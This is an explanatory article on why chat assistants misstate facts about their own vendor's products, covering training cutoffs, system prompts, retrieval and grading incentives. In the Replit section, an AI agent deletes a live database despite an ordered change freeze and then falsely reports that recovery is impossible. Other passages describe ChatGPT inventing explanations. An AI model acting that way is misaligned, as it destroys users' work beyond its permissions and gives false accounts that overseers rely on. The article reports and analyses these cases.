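# Why language models are unreliable about their own vendor's products and deployment surfaces

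## Where an assistant's statements about itself come from

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text, and an app built around that model. Users sometimes ask an assistant self-referential questions, such as which model is answering, what a subscription costs, whether the app has a certain feature, or where to find the switch for it. Assistants often get these wrong, even when the company that runs the assistant has the right answer on its own website. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Hallucinations about the assistant's own product are surprising because users could reasonably expect an assistant to have accurate information about its own app.

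A language model is a less reliable source on its vendor's products than a member of the company's staff, who can check the price list or ask a colleague.

### "Does this app remember my past chats?"

The vendor is the company that offers the assistant to the public, and usually the one that developed the model. It usually publishes the correct answer to the question, but that answer is several paragraphs long.

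According to OpenAI's help-centre article *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT, for example, can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, but only while the Memory setting is on and only as far as the user's plan and region allow. The controls also differ by platform and workspace, and OpenAI warns that a setting in the article may not be available in the reader's account yet. At the start of a temporary chat, the user chooses whether ChatGPT may use existing memories. The chat adds no new ones unless the user later saves it.

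Anthropic's Claude has two features that a user might mean by "remember". Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a search through old conversations, which comes with paid plans, and a separate memory that Claude builds as the user chats. Memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans, but off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's own computer. Neither feature includes incognito chats, and an Enterprise customer that manages its own encryption keys cannot search past chats.

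The correct answers also change over time. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), dates that ability to 10 April 2025. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reports that Claude's chat search went first to Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers, and not yet to Pro users. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give 25 August 2026 as the date when memory began to work across chat and Cowork. Someone who repeated a correct 2025 answer today would be wrong on several points.

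### How the answer gets made

All assistants produce replies in much the same way. The app first takes the conversation so far, including the new question, and adds text that the user normally never sees, such as the vendor's instructions. Everything the model can read while answering is called its context. The model uses the context to calculate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. The software picks a likely token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

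No step in this loop compares the reply with the actual app. If the reply is right about memory, the information must have come from one of four places.

One source is the text on which the developer trained the model. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, including public web pages, forums and blogs. OpenAI's example is the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The guesses start out close to random and improve as training adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that make it up. The finished model holds no copies of the text. A help page on memory affects those numbers slightly, if at all, and its effect is mixed with that of every news story and forum complaint on the same subject. Engadget's list of plans and Anthropic's current one may both have influenced the parameters, but neither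 is stored as a document the model can look up.

Training text also stops at a date, the training cutoff, after which it contains little or nothing. Anthropic's help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8. A model's knowledge of a given subject is often current only to an earlier date, called its effective cutoff. The memory question shows how much a few weeks can matter. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's cutoff as June 2026 and its release date as 1 September 2026. Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August, so the model was released with no training text about how its own app had handled memory for the past week.

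Post-training is another possible source. It turns a text predictor into an assistant with a name, a manner and rules, and OpenAI describes it as the step that makes a model "safer and more usable". During this step, a model can learn to call itself Claude or ChatGPT and to describe its own abilities in certain ways. If the developer's examples taught the model to reply that it keeps nothing between conversations, it could keep giving that reply after the vendor has added a memory feature. Post-training also ends before release, so it can't teach the model about prices the vendor sets later.

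The context is more current than the training data. Its most important part here is the system prompt, text that the vendor or a developer places before the conversation and that the model reads each time. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current facts about models and products. The prompt Anthropic published for one model, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists "Search and reference past chats" and "generate memory from chat history" among the features that a user can switch on or off. From that list, the model can tell a user that these settings exist, but not whether they are on.

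Tool descriptions can close some of that gap. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a search of old chats, that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. When a developer supplies tools, Anthropic's software writes their definitions into the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. A description of a past-chat search tool is therefore good evidence that the session has one. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 how it came to have rules that were missing from its published prompt. The model replied that extra blocks follow the core prompt, depending on what is on in the session, including memory notes and past-chat tools. This is a model's account of itself, so it calls for caution, but it is consistent with Anthropic's separate statement that many chats use versions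 of the prompt other than the published one.

The last possible source is retrieval, in which a tool fetches documents during the conversation and places them in the context. An answer is grounded if the assistant bases it on an identified current source rather than on what the model learned in training. For the memory question, retrieval could bring in the vendor's help article, with the rule for each plan. It could also bring in an old conversation, which would show that the assistant can access one. The app has to offer the tool for either to happen, and by default in Anthropic's software, the model chooses whether to call it.

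Beyond these sources, the model has no view of the company, the app's screens or the user's account. It cannot see the settings menu or the subscription record unless the app or a tool copies them into the context. OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* tells customers that ChatGPT has no visibility into how its systems are running, and that a reply such as "I don't currently have access to memory" does not come from a real-time check. The model bases such replies on the conversation so far.

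When ChatGPT wrongly says it has no access to memory, OpenAI suggests typing "You now have access to memory." This changes no setting, but it adds to the text the model is responding to, which can be enough to change the answer. It would presumably work about as well on an account where memory really was off, so OpenAI's other suggestion is a better test. That suggestion is to ask ChatGPT to save a note to memory and see whether it does.

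### Model, product and surface

So far "the assistant" has meant several things, and the memory question can't be answered without distinguishing them. The model is the trained network. The product is the app or service around it, with its features, plans and limits. A deployment surface is a place where people use a model, such as a web app, a phone app, a browser extension or another company's software. Memory is a feature of the product. A conversation doesn't change the numbers that make up the network. When an assistant "remembers" something, the app has stored some text and placed it in the context of a later chat.

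One model can run on many surfaces. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 lists the chat apps, Claude Code, Cowork, a browsing agent for Chrome, add-ons for Excel, PowerPoint and Google Workspace, and a version for Slack. Claude Fable 5.1 is also sold through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The API, the interface through which developers' software sends text to a model, handles memory in nearly the opposite way from the app. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software has to resend the whole conversation with every request or the model won't have the earlier turns. (A test feature now lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) The developer can also write earlier "replies" that the model never produced. Anthropic's updates to its consumer system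 prompt do not apply to the API, so a model reached this way may have no product facts in its context.

A language model may also run inside another company's product. Box, a file-storage company, offers Claude Fable 5 to its customers, and Box's *AWS Claude Fable 5 model card* lists Anthropic as the model's provider and Amazon Web Services as its host. A Box customer who asks whether "this app" remembers past chats is asking about Box's software, so even an accurate Anthropic help page on memory does not answer the question. A model that answers from its training text, where Claude's name will mostly appear beside Anthropic's own app, could easily describe that app instead of Box's.

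One product can also contain several models, so two people using the same app may be talking to different ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an update on 7 October gave most paying users of ChatGPT's chat tab GPT-6 Sol and users of the Free and Go plans GPT-6 Luna, while the Pro reasoning option continued to use GPT-6 Astra.

### Six kinds of self-referential question

It helps to sort questions about the assistant by where the answer could be found and how long it stays true.

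| Kind of question | Example | Which source could hold the answer | How fast the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is speaking | "Are you GPT-6 Sol?" | The system prompt, if the vendor or developer put the name there | With each release, or at once if the user switches models |
| What exists and how to use it | "Where do I turn memory on?" | The vendor's help pages, through retrieval; the system prompt for main products | Within weeks |
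| Price, limits and availability | "How much can I use on my plan?" | Current pricing and help pages, plus the user's account record | Within days or weeks, and differently by plan and region |
| How data is handled | "Does deleting a chat delete the memory of it?" | The vendor's policies and help pages, plus the user's own settings | Within months, or at once if the user changes a setting |
| What works in this session | "Can you search my old chats?" | Tool descriptions and feature notes in the context, or an attempt to use the tool | From one session to the next |
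| Why something just happened | "Why did you stop halfway?" | The vendor's logs, or an error message if one reached the context | From minute to minute |

The third column does not include training text. Training text can contain answers to some of these questions, and an answer about an old, stable feature may still be right, but nothing in the text shows whether it is.

A user who asks about an assistant's memory may want to know whether the feature exists, whether their plan includes it, what data the company keeps, or whether the assistant can currently recall last Thursday's conversation. A system prompt that lists the memory setting gives the assistant enough information to answer only the first question.

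Correct answers about prices and limits can quickly become outdated. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan, reopened its $200 plan to new subscribers and announced changes to the usage included in the $200 plan. On 29 October it cancelled the reduction for that plan and doubled the allowance for its work and coding tools on two other plans. Questions about availability are even harder to answer, because vendors often release a feature to some accounts, plans or regions before others. On 20 October OpenAI began releasing locked chats, which hide chosen conversations from the regular history, and said they were "rolling out gradually". During such a rollout, the correct answer differs between users, and users cannot find out from the help page whether they have the feature yet.

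Data handling changes more slowly, but an outdated answer about it can do more harm. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from what Claude remembered. Anthropic states that in the current version, the related memory entries stay until the user deletes them separately. A user who gets the old answer might delete a chat about a private matter and believe that the memory entries are gone too.

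The last row is the hardest to fill from anything a model can read. The explanation for a failed upload or a reply that broke off is usually in the vendor's logs, and OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT cannot access these. Sometimes the vendor can supply a likely explanation in advance. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a note that a user may have chosen a more powerful model, Claude Fable 5.2, and that a safety mechanism may have redirected the query to Opus 5. With this note, the model can explain to a puzzled user what may have happened, but it cannot determine from the note whether the query was redirected in that conversation.

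## Training cutoffs and products that launch after training

Developers collect a model's training text before they train and test the model, and they publish the launch announcement and help pages last. The training text therefore cannot describe the finished product. After the launch, the vendor keeps changing the app while the model's parameters stay the same. Google engineers Schmid and McDonald (2026) write of their company's Gemini models in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that "our models don't know about themselves when they're trained".

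In a June 2026 talk, published online by Conffab as *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, McDonald put the time between freezing a model's dataset and releasing the model at six to twelve months, partly because teams may go back and forth between post-training and evaluation. The gap can be longer because developers often reuse a dataset for the next generation of models.

### From cutoff to launch

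The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, gives the end of January 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. The latest text about Anthropic that the model could have learned from was therefore 75 days old on the date of the prompt, and none of it could have reported the launch of Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt supplies the model's name and a short list of products.

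The gap kept growing. When Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, anyone still using Opus 4.7 had a model whose training data ended 129 days earlier and did not cover the new release.

Other 2026 models have similar gaps. The dates below come from the Opus 4.7 prompt, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and its page for Fable 5.1, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and ChatGPT's release notes. Where Anthropic gives only a month, the gap is counted from the last day of that month, so the true gap may be longer.

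| Model | Stated cutoff | First public date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Release, 1 September 2026 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of January 2026 | System prompt, 16 April 2026 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | First limited release, 3 September 2026 | 126 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | Release, 9 June 2026 | 129 |

All four gaps are shorter than McDonald's six to twelve months, but they only measure how old the training data is when a model launches. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, and by then the model's training data will be 14 months old. Moving to a newer model does not always help. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a customer who switches from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 gets a better model, but its knowledge of Anthropic's products is no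 more recent.

### One hundred changes in four months

How much a model misses depends on how fast the product changes. ChatGPT's release notes contain 100 separately headed entries from 1 July to 30 October 2026, leaving out one that OpenAI printed twice. July had 18, August 26, September 37 and October 19. Sixteen of the September entries appeared on a single day, the 29th.

| Main subject | Entries | Example |
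|---|---|---|
| New or changed features | 67 | Paying users can upload audio files (6 October) |
| Models | 11 | GPT-6.1 Terra arrives in the work and coding tools (26 October) |
| Plans, prices and limits | 9 | Custom instructions on paid plans can run to 5,000 characters, up from 1,500 (15 July) |
| Wider availability by region, plan or device | 8 | ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area (13 July) |
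| Retirements | 5 | OpenAI announces the end of its Atlas browser (9 July) |

Sorting the entries involves some judgement, since many touch on more than one subject. The total also understates the number of changes, as the main entry for 7 August alone lists eleven. Business customers have additional notes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) report that on 26 October the company stopped affected Enterprise workspaces from creating new custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose. The consumer notes had mentioned only a planned retirement.

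Suppose a model answering questions in ChatGPT had a cutoff of 30 June 2026 and no other information. Most of the hundred entries add something, so its most common mistake would probably be to deny that a feature exists. It might tell a user that ChatGPT can't make restaurant reservations (it has been able to since 10 August) or that nobody can change a project's memory setting after creating it (users have been able to since 14 August). The retirements would cause the opposite mistake. The model could recommend Atlas, which OpenAI scheduled to stop working on 9 August, or explain how to start a group chat, which OpenAI stopped allowing on 9 July. For limits that had changed, it would give the old number. Some entries, such as faster loading of long conversations, would hardly affect any answer.

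Voice limits changed especially quickly. On 8 July OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice feature to a new model, GPT-Live-1, with a smaller version for Free users. On 9 September it set new daily limits:

- Go users get up to 3 hours with GPT-Live-1 mini, and lose access to the full GPT-Live-1.
- Plus users get up to 3 hours with GPT-Live-1.
- Pro users get up to 15 hours on the $100 plan and unlimited use on the $200 plan.

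Plus and Pro users also stopped dropping to the smaller model when they reached a limit. The model with the June cutoff would not have seen the name GPT-Live-1 in any launch announcement. A model trained up to 31 August could know the name but still be wrong about the Go plan and about what happens when a Plus user runs out of time. The list does not cover the $500 Pro plan of 29 September. On 15 October, OpenAI began replacing the voice model with GPT-Live-1.1.

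A correct answer about a product can become outdated within days. On 13 August OpenAI launched Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a user's activity in other Mac apps, and said it was not available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. One week later it opened the feature to Pro users in all of those places. If a model's training cutoff fell between the two dates, its training data would include the restriction but not its removal.

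GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff was two months before this period began, so all hundred entries postdate its training data. The changes have continued since. OpenAI's *Nota Keluaran* (2026), the Malay edition of its release notes, reports that on 13 November the company introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for purchases once the user approves them.

### Old versions in the training data

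A model's effective cutoff on a subject can be years earlier than its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and gave it a measurable definition, the date of the version of a resource, such as Wikipedia, that most closely matches what the model learned.

They estimated it using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For each token in the text, the model gives a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

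perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text similar to what the model saw often in training gets a low score.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores, and averaged the rest by month. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. The method does not need access to the training data, but the researchers chose models with public or described data so that they could check the results.

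For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, knowledge of Wikipedia best matched the version from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama models' knowledge best matched versions from 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

The researchers searched the training sets and found two causes. First, a new crawl of the web contains a lot of old text, because old pages and copies of them stay online. Second, developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can remain alongside the new one. One model, FalconRW, was trained on data that deliberately excluded Wikipedia's own site, but it still learned Wikipedia text from copies elsewhere and best matched versions from around January 2020.

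These are small models from several years ago, and nobody in this work tested help pages or price lists, but both causes could easily apply to them. When a vendor changes a usage limit, it can quickly update its help page, but blog posts, videos and forum answers that gave the old limit stay up. A model trained a month after the change might therefore have seen the old number far more often than the new one. This is an inference, and the size of the effect for product facts is unknown.

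A newer study, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about how to read the perplexity results. The study prompted models with "In 1960 there", varied the year, and recorded the tense of the verb that each model predicted next. It defined a model's current year as the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 base models (models before post-training), this year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, the perplexity method gave May 2019.

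The verb test is clearly a better way to guess the training cutoff. But Cheng and colleagues were trying to measure which version of a particular resource a model had learned best. A model can have the right general sense of the year and still have learned Wikipedia mostly from older copies. So part of the 2.71 years may be a real lag in the model's knowledge, but the comparison can't show how much.

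Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models for the current year and then tried to change their answers. Naming a different year in the system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed the year implied by the models' verb tenses in only 1.7%. Additional training on data with altered years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. This suggests that a model could give today's date correctly and still describe the vendor's plans as they were in its training text. The study tested only years and verb tenses, so this too is an inference.

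### Old facts as the default answer

Even a model that learned about a change during training may not use that knowledge. The best evidence comes from Vietnam, which on 1 July 2025 cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) turned the official conversion tables into 7,995 test questions and recorded both the old and new answers wherever they differ. Questions about places the reform left unchanged served as a control to separate outdated answers from ordinary mistakes.

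The study covered 67 models, at least 20 of which knew about the reform. When asked about old addresses with no mention of the date, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Depending on the model, between 14% and 100% of answers gave only the old province, with no sign that it might be out of date. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the share of correct answers to as much as 100%, so the models already had the new information.

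The position of the date made a difference. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses and one run per model, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, where some providers already insert it. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the researchers turned reasoning on and put an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models no longer gave any old-only answers.

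When a vendor renames its plans or rearranges its settings menu, that one decision similarly makes many separate facts outdated on the same day. If models handle product facts the way they handle provinces, a model could describe the old plans even though its training data included the announcement of the new ones. Users may make this more likely by asking about a feature under its old name, much as the test questions used old addresses. However, the effect could be weaker for products because there is less old text to outweigh the new. People had been writing about Vietnam's provinces for decades, while a subscription plan may be only a few months old.

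Phan and Nguyen also describe a more relevant benchmark, evolveQA, built partly from update notices for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Models often picked the current answer from a multiple-choice list but gave an outdated one when they had to write the answer themselves. The cloud-service questions are about products, though not products made by the models' own vendors.

### ChatGPT on its own advertisements

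OpenAI's US test of advertisements in ChatGPT, announced on a Monday in February 2026, shows what can happen when people ask about a feature in its first days. According to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, the test at first included only some of the signed-in adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI planned to include the rest within several weeks and to add logged-out users in the next round. ChatGPT did not show ads near sensitive topics such as mental health and politics. It had no set number of ads to show, and a spokesperson said it would show them only when they were relevant.

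An AdExchanger reporter who was not seeing any ads asked ChatGPT why. It answered that the reporter was using a web browser and that sponsored ads were appearing only on mobile, and it made a chart to explain this. An OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that the answer was entirely untrue and that ads would appear on both mobile and desktop.

Nobody has established why ChatGPT said this. AdExchanger does not report which model answered or whether it searched the web first. The training cutoff would explain the answer well, since any model in use that week must have finished training before OpenAI announced the test. The model's training text could have contained earlier plans or rumours about ads, but not the announced rules. If the model did search, it may have found an inaccurate article or misread an accurate one, and the error would then have come from retrieval. Neither explanation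 accounts for why it gave a definite reason instead of saying that it didn't know. That depends more on how developers train models to respond.

A good answer would have listed the possible explanations: the wrong plan, an account outside the test, an excluded topic or no relevant ad. Someone with OpenAI's announcement could have written that list, but knowing which explanation applied would have required access to the reporter's account.

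### Retired model names in generated code

Programmers meet the same problem when they ask a model to write code that uses its own vendor's product, such as asking Gemini for a program that calls Gemini. The problem is easier to measure here because the code either uses the current software or doesn't. Such a program usually relies on an SDK (software development kit), a library of ready-made code for calling the vendor's API, and it also has to name the model it calls.

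In his talk, McDonald described how Google's models lagged behind its SDKs. Google launched its first SDK for them in 2023 with the PaLM 2 models, which shipped while engineers were still writing the SDK. The models did not begin to learn how to use it until Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Google then replaced that SDK with a new one. McDonald expected models to be able to use the replacement from about early to mid-2026, but Google had already launched another new API at the end of 2025.

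In the meantime, the models kept writing code for the old SDK. McDonald showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same request as an earlier model, still used the old SDK. It also named a Gemini 1.0 model that Google had shut down, so the program would fail on its first run. A user who relied on Gemini for coding posted *When will Gemini Pro 2.5 have the knowledge of the new GenAI* on Google's developer forum. The user needed to move an app to the new SDK, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept referring back to the old one.

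To measure how often this happens, Google's Schmid and McDonald wrote 117 requests for Python or TypeScript programs that use Gemini, and counted a result as a failure if it used an old SDK. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash each succeeded on 6.8% of the requests. McDonald said in the talk that the older 2.5 series had scored 0%. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro current information about Google's models and SDKs, its score rose from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The model could evidently write the programs but had lacked up-to-date information.

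McDonald called the method "scrappy". It checks which SDK the program uses, not whether the program works, and it does not count retired model names separately. Some requests asked for Gemini 2.0 by name, and that name is closely associated with the old SDK in the training data. Still, these limitations are unlikely to account for the results, which come from the company with the most reason to want better ones.

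Old code persists for much the same reason as old Wikipedia text. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) attributes the problem to public code collections full of outdated calls, which models learn during pre-training. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites one study in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of such calls. It also cites a study in which 37.4% of the API calls suggested by GPT-3.5, a much older model, were deprecated, meaning their makers had advised against using them. That figure covers software in general, not OpenAI's own API.

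Model names go out of date faster than most software. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) lists dates for several Google models. The September 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 lasted exactly a year, and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted from February 2025 to June 2026. If new text takes six to twelve months to reach users in a released model, a name may have only a few months left by the time a model can recommend it.

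Retirement notices can also come too late to appear in a new model's training data. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, Anthropic gives 60 days, and notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks. Every gap between cutoff and launch in the table above is longer than 60 days. Anthropic could therefore announce and complete a retirement between a new model's cutoff and its launch, and the new model could suggest the retired model on the day it launches.

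Vendors can reduce the problem by training on their own current software. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, succeeded on more than 70% of Google's requests without help. McDonald attributed this to a later cutoff and said Google had started using its SDK in post-training. The model still needed the extra information to reach 90%.

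## Why the assistant guesses instead of saying it does not know

A gap in the training text explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it states a false one instead. ChatGPT, for example, could have told AdExchanger's reporter that it had no information about the missing ads.

### The answer that fits most apps

Suppose a user asks an assistant where to report a bad reply. The model has no information about the app's current menus, but its training text includes help pages for many other apps, which often send the reader to Settings, then Help, then "Report a problem". The model writes those words because they are a likely continuation. The answer is right if the app happens to have that menu, but if the vendor put the option behind an icon under each reply, the answer is false and the user can't tell from its wording.

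Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, showed mathematically that a model trained to predict text will make errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. They began with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A program sees a plausible sentence and labels it as valid or as an error. Half of the test sentences come from true text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if one counts a sentence as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The model's error rate when it writes sentences of its own then has a lower limit:

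err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_IIV is the share of sentences the model mislabels, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and ordinary pre-training keeps it small.

For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that must name a date can only spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date then gets 1/365, which is below the 1/364 cutoff for a valid date, so the model labels every date as an error, including the right one. True birthdays make up half the test, so the model gets half the test wrong and err_IIV is 1/2. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7%.

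"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also covers facts that appear only rarely in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of all birthday facts wrong.

Many product facts are like birthdays in that a model cannot infer them from other facts. The name "Plus" does not imply three hours of voice a day, and a limit that the vendor sets after the training cutoff is not in the training text at all. Menu locations are more predictable because apps tend to have similar layouts. A model will therefore often be right about menus by analogy, which probably makes users more willing to believe it when it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues did not test product facts, so this paragraph extends their argument.

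Telling a model not to guess may not help. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

### No points for "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do this well enough because of how developers measure progress. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a false answer. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

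When a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Suppose a model is asked ten questions about where a setting is and has a 20% chance of being right on each. Guessing on all ten earns two points on average, compared with zero for saying it does not know, but it also sends an average of eight users to the wrong menu.

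Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that graders should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table applies the formula to three levels of confidence. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

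| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Answering "I don't know" scores zero in every column. The researchers want the main benchmarks to include these penalties, because a separate hallucination test can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

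Human preferences can also encourage guessing. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training rewards the assistant for replies that the second model rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than admitting ignorance.

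These arguments show that the incentives favor guessing, but not how strongly they affect any particular assistant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training also reduces some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else. The two groups seem to define hallucination differently, since Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer, which would presumably include an abstention. For product questions, the reply is more useful because the vendor already has the answers, and a user who hears "I don't know" can usually find the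 right help page in a minute or two. A high confidence threshold, such as 0.9, would suit these questions.

### Questions that assume a feature or a cause

The user's wording can also push a model towards a false answer. A user who asks "Where do I turn on dark mode for the sidebar?" assumes that the setting exists, and one who asks "Why did you stop halfway?" assumes that the assistant knows why it stopped. Accepting the assumption is the usual way to continue the conversation, whereas rejecting it requires information that the assumption is wrong. Post-training may make this worse, because human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes.

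The blog AI Weirdness describes ChatGPT inventing an explanation for a mistake it had not made. The blogger complained that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late, although it had given her no such advice. ChatGPT apologised, said it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to do better with radishes. This single anecdote does not show how often the same thing happens with product questions.

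### Replit's "impossible" rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, which sells a browser-based programming service. The agent ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Stack (2025). Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

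In posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible and that the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin later found that the rollback did work, though Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback also reverts database changes.

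The agent had not seen that guide. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Masad promised a fix that would force the agent to search those docs. Replit's changelog entry *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the agent now had direct access to all of Replit's documentation.

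The missing guide explains why the agent did not know the answer, but its false answer probably came from how other programming setups typically work. In many of them, going back to an earlier version of the code leaves the database unchanged, so a programmer who had never used Replit might well have guessed the same. The conversation may also have contributed, since a claim that nothing could be saved is consistent with the agent's earlier admission of total destruction. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

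Lemkin and several news outlets called the answer a lie. Fortune left open the possibility that the agent was unaware of the recovery options, and Masad's account makes this the more likely explanation.

The case also shows that right-or-wrong grading fits real use badly. On a benchmark, the agent would have scored zero for either "impossible" or "I don't know". For Lemkin, "impossible" nearly meant losing the data, according to SaaStr, while "I don't know" would have meant losing only the time it took to try the rollback. He later told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

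### Grok on its own suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users' posts there. The suspension lasted about 20 minutes. Users then asked Grok about it, and The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* and The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) recorded several of the answers:

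| What the user asked | What Grok answered |
|---|---|
| Why X had taken the account down | Inappropriate posts, which xAI had since removed |
| Whether X had suspended the account | "No, it's not true", and the rumour was probably misinformation |
| A question about the suspension, wording not reported | It followed a statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza |
| Why X had removed the account | The reason "remains unclear", but now-deleted Grok posts had blamed the Gaza statement |

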